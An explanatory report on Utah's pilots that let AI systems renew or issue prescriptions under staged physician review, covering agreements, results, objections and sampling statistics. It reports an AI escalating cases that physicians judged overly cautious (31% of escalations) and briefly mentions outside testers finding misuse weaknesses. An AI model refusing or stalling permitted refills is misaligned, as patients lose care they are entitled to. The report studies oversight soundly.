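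Suppose a reviewer catches a third of errors unaided and also corrects every error the checker finds. If the two tend to miss different errors, only about 28% would get past both, and an error rate of 5% would fall to 1.4%. They will probably miss some of the same omissions, so the real error rate would be higher. False alarms could lead the reviewer to change good drafts or stop taking the flags seriously. The checker should therefore point to the suspect sentence, or name what is missing, so that the reviewer can judge the warning against the patient's message.

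## Moving a decision from doctors to AI in stages: Utah's prescription pilots

Reviewers who check every AI draft miss many errors and spend much of their time on drafts that were fine. An institution could instead have people check every case at first, then reduce their oversight as the AI proves reliable. Utah is testing this approach with prescriptions. When one of its pilots starts, a physician has to approve each prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. If the results are good enough, the AI sends prescriptions itself and physicians read them afterwards, at first all of them and later only a sample.

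### What the agreements suspend

Only licensed professionals may prescribe in Utah, so an AI company needs special permission. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can grant that permission through a "regulatory mitigation agreement". The Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2024) defines this as one that lets a company use AI despite a law or rule that might impede it. The agency that regulates the field, which for prescriptions is the Division of Professional Licensing, also has to sign. An agreement lasts up to 12 months unless the office extends it, and the office can end it at any time.

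Utah signed its first such agreement on prescriptions with Doctronic in October 2025 and announced it in January 2026. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the division won't enforce the ban on unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI renews a drug on an approved list, but this promise covers nothing else the company does.

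All three pilots described here preserve a patient's right to sue. The Doctronic agreement "does not waive or modify any legal remedies" of people harmed by the AI. A summary by the Utah Department of Commerce states the same rule for Legion, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. For Nolla, which prescribes acne treatments, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says patients keep their malpractice claims.

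That right is worth less if the company's terms of service disclaim responsibility. Doctronic's terms stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In a policy memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office's FAQ now states that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either insure themselves against malpractice claims involving AI or set aside their own funds to cover them. The agreement Doctronic signed in 2025 contained neither condition, though Doctronic tells patients in *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* that it has malpractice insurance.

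A physician's name appears on every AI prescription, including those that no physician reads. According to the FAQ, this puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order". But under the Doctronic agreement, the division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal left to the AI, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The patient may still be able to sue, but the physician's licence is not at risk. It would be harsh to punish physicians for cases they never saw, but without that risk, naming them does little to make anyone more careful.

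### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Suppose a man in rural Utah is about to run out of blood pressure tablets. He goes to Doctronic's website, proves his identity and uploads a photo of the bottle. The AI checks the label against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. It then asks why he takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and lab tests. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4.

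The list covers about 190 drugs, among them antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and the list also leaves out injectables and short courses of antibiotics. A case goes to a physician if:

- Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule;
- the patient's answers conflict, fall outside clinical guidelines or suggest that the drug is causing problems;
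- the patient asks for a physician;
- the pharmacist has doubts.

Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI, and they can still send it to a physician after Doctronic's own reviewers step back. But a pharmacist who sees only the prescription can't tell whether the AI misunderstood the man's answers.

### Which cases Doctronic's physicians review

Published accounts disagree about the stages. Dinsmore, a law firm, says physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random checks of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that the 10% check starts in the second phase.

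The agreement sets out a slower handover. In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients in total, physicians review every AI renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself and physicians review every decision afterward. In phase three, physicians review only a sample of 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state originally counted prescriptions across all groups of medicines to decide when phase one could end, but it has since changed that rule. According to the FAQ, each group now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves. Nothing in the FAQ suggests that the state has dropped the full review in phase two.

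The change is a clear improvement. With about 190 drugs on the list, the original 250 patients averaged little more than one per drug, and uneventful contraceptive renewals could have helped to release blood thinners from review. The list has at least nine drug classes, and if the groups match them, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before every drug moves to the next stage.

The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, how often the AI approves a request and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy. It sets no threshold for success on any of these measures, so the office has to decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

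### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, according to TechTarget. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate.

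The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician reviewed only the disputed cases, which could raise the rate but never lower it. That physician might have rejected some of the renewals that the first one approved.

At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and neither physician would be satisfied with about 22. In phase two, all 22 would go to the pharmacy before any physician had read them. These renewals wouldn't necessarily harm anyone. In an earlier status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who deliberately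 tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users.

Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious, or about 87 of every 1,000 requests. In a data sheet quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it isn't rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, patients will be using a less cautious AI than the one that produced these five months of results.

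Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews behind all these figures, and the company needs good results to advance. The office has begun an independent review. Fierce Healthcare also cautions that the sample was small.

### The medical board asks the state to stop

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on 20 April asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a refill is a medical decision, because someone has to adjust doses, look for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Without these checks, patients could stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

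The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The two agencies added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory, and they criticised its members for acting outside a public meeting.

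The agencies' reply reasonably answered the demand for an immediate halt. But the board's argument is strongest against phase two, when no physician checks a refill in advance. The agencies said that the AI would first have to show consistent safety and that a clinician would review prescriptions soon after the AI issued them, but by then a patient may have taken the wrong drug. They were also too confident about phase one, because a physician can approve a refill without catching an error. They denied that the state had any financial interest in the pilot, but this doesn't address the concern about the company's financial interest.

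In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, described the state's message as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it." Board members now meet regularly with the office in a working group that comments on new proposals before the state signs them.

In May, Public Citizen supported the board and urged the office, whose expertise is in technology, to defer to the board on medical questions. It objected that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous", and that most of the evidence for these systems comes from simulations and the companies themselves. Doctronic's application, for example, relies on a study co-written by both of its founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. Because urgent-care visits are for new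 complaints, the study is weak evidence that the AI can judge whether someone should take a blood thinner for another 90 days.

Public Citizen also worried that injured patients would struggle to get the records they need. Doctronic must log every decision its AI makes, but the agreement exempts the AI from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. A patient who wants to prove that the AI ignored her answer about bleeding may have to sue to get the log.

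The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June to express concern and urge it to press for strong safeguards.

### The case for easier refills

Emergency physician Leana Wen wrote that many patients struggle to reach the right person at a doctor's office, or learn that they need an appointment first, according to Deseret News (2026). The office's May memo cited an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. People without one may stop taking their medication.

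The memo also compares the AI with current practice, in which covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at each patient. A pharmacist in Utah may already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. If these are the real alternatives, it is unfair to compare Doctronic with a doctor who knows the patient and has time to think.

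But the office concedes that these comparisons have limits. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may remember him. Surescripts doesn't reliably show lab results or a specialist's instruction to stop a drug, and this information matters most for the long-term illnesses that Doctronic's patients have. Doctronic also doesn't tell the original prescriber about a renewal. It leaves that to the patient, although it does update his Surescripts history, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

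The office considered requiring patients to give access to their full medical record or attend a free video appointment before renewal. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to do one of these and record why they decline, because a strict rule could exclude people who have no regular doctor. It also reasoned that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the memo's other proposals, which support requiring records for some drugs. Under these proposals, patients on certain blood thinners would need current lab values on file, and patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

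The memo also proposed screening questions about bleeding, regular physician visits for several riskier drugs and the removal of flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The state has removed flecainide, along with the headache drug butalbital. Its list of changes to the contract doesn't include the other safeguards.

Supporters often cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Easier refills can prevent only some of those deaths. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, including for people who can't afford the drug. The pilot could show how many more people keep taking their medicine when refills are easier, but after three months the office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for the later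 phases.

### Where Doctronic stood in late 2026

Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. In July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot's first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and continuing it requires a new decision by the office, according to the FAQ. The FAQ contains no such decision and no indication that any group of medicines has reached phase two.

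Doctronic tells patients on its website that "a human physician does not need to approve each individual renewal". That describes phase two, but in phase one a physician must approve each renewal. A patient who relies on the website could therefore be wrong about whether a doctor has read her answers.

Federal regulators could still object, since a state can't waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for the agency's permission.

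### Legion: psychiatric medicines

Legion's AI renews maintenance drugs for mental illness, such as common antidepressants. It is not allowed to issue new prescriptions, change doses or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must pass the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

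These triggers are more specific than Doctronic's, but they work only if the patient reveals the problem and the AI recognises it. A patient who fears losing her antidepressant has a reason to play down her symptoms. A psychiatrist on a video call might notice that she is speaking unusually fast, which a questionnaire would not detect.

Legion's first 250 requests must also each be approved by a physician before reaching a pharmacy, and the physicians' rate of agreement with the AI must exceed 98%. Physicians then review the next 1,000 requests after the fact, and the rate must exceed 99% before Legion can move to monthly random samples. If the state calculates agreement the same way for both companies, Doctronic would have failed the first stage with either its 91% rate or its more generous figure of 97%.

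### Nolla: first prescriptions for acne

Nolla's AI chooses treatments for adults with acne, whereas a renewal continues a treatment that a clinician chose. The company announced the pilot on 5 October 2026, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported that the AI was already prescribing for some patients. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

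The state offsets the greater responsibility with a much narrower list of drugs. The AI may prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe any oral drug, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. It must block or escalate requests from anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has an organ impairment or another condition that makes the treatment unsafe. Patients can message a physician for free at any time.

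For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription. The AI then prescribes directly for up to 500 patients while a physician reviews every case at least weekly. After that, a physician reads 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. According to the FAQ, the AI must also not have missed any of the exclusions. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, so if the first began with the announcement, the 10% reviews can't start before the end of December.

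| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approval before sending | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Monthly sample | 5–10% | Random, size not specified in the state's summary | 10% |
| Required agreement | No figure in the agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | 95% |

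### What a clean record proves

Suppose Nolla finishes its first stage without a serious adverse event. How dangerous could the AI still be? If a share p of prescriptions causes serious harm, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the highest true rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence.

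| Cases without a serious event | Highest compatible rate | Events in 10,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

The true rate may be far lower, and for an acne cream it almost certainly is, but the evidence for that comes from decades of experience with the drug, not from 100 patients. A serious error in 1.2% of blood thinner renewals would be alarming, and 250 cases without one can't rule out that rate. A company would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

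A first stage with no patient injuries also reflects the physicians' work. If they blocked three dangerous prescriptions, no patient came to harm, but the AI on its own would have failed three times. To judge whether the AI is ready to work alone, the state should count the dangerous prescriptions that physicians blocked as well as patient injuries.

Some harm also appears only after the review is over. Eight weeks is probably enough to notice that a cream irritates the skin. But a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing could get a 90-day renewal, have a physician approve it the following week, and fall ill after the pilot has moved to its next stage.

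### Agreement with a physician

Agreement is easier to measure than harm because every reviewed case produces a result, but the samples are still small. To exceed 98% in 250 cases, Legion can have at most four disagreements. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would have about a 13% chance of passing by luck. It would almost certainly fail the next stage, which allows nine disagreements in 1,000, but by then patients would have received about 30 prescriptions that a physician disputed.

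Even a perfect agreement rate shows only that the AI and the physician reached the same conclusions. Both can wrongly approve a renewal if neither sees the lab result that reveals a kidney problem. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may also accept it because of automation bias, which raises the agreement rate without making patients safer.

Agreement rates also give every disagreement the same weight. Nolla could reach 95% with five disputed prescriptions in 100, whether the physicians preferred a different cream or discovered that the patient was pregnant. The separate rule against missed exclusions covers the worst of these cases. Doctronic's practice of rating each disagreement by risk also helps, though someone outside the company should do the rating.

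In a stronger test, physicians would decide some cases using the patient's full medical record, without seeing the AI's answer. The state could also follow patients for six months and compare them with similar people who renewed the same drugs through a clinic. That would cost more than counting approvals, but it would measure whether patients do better or worse.

### What a 10% sample would miss

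Reviewing a sample of prescriptions protects very few of the patients whose prescriptions are wrong. If physicians review 10%, they will never see nine out of ten wrong prescriptions unless something else draws attention to them. Even when they do review a wrong prescription, the patient may already have taken the drug.

A sample can also miss a fault in the system. Suppose an AI issues 5,000 renewals in a month and ten of them are dangerous. A physician who reads a random 10% has about a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten. At 5%, the lower end of Doctronic's range, that chance rises to 60%. If the physician recognises only a third of the dangerous renewals they read, as in Biro's test of doctors checking AI drafts, a 10% sample has less than a 30% chance of exposing any.

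Adding every escalated case, as Nolla's plan does, helps catch unnecessary caution and problems the AI noticed, but not warning signs it missed. Reports of side effects can reveal some of those missed signs, if patients connect the symptom with the drug and know whom to tell.

The sampling rate should therefore depend on the drug. Physicians could read every renewal of a blood thinner before it goes out, but only a few renewals of allergy tablets. They could also read a minimum number of cases per drug each month, since a 10% sample of 30 renewals is only three. The Doctronic agreement already lets the state keep a riskier group of medicines in phase one while others move on.
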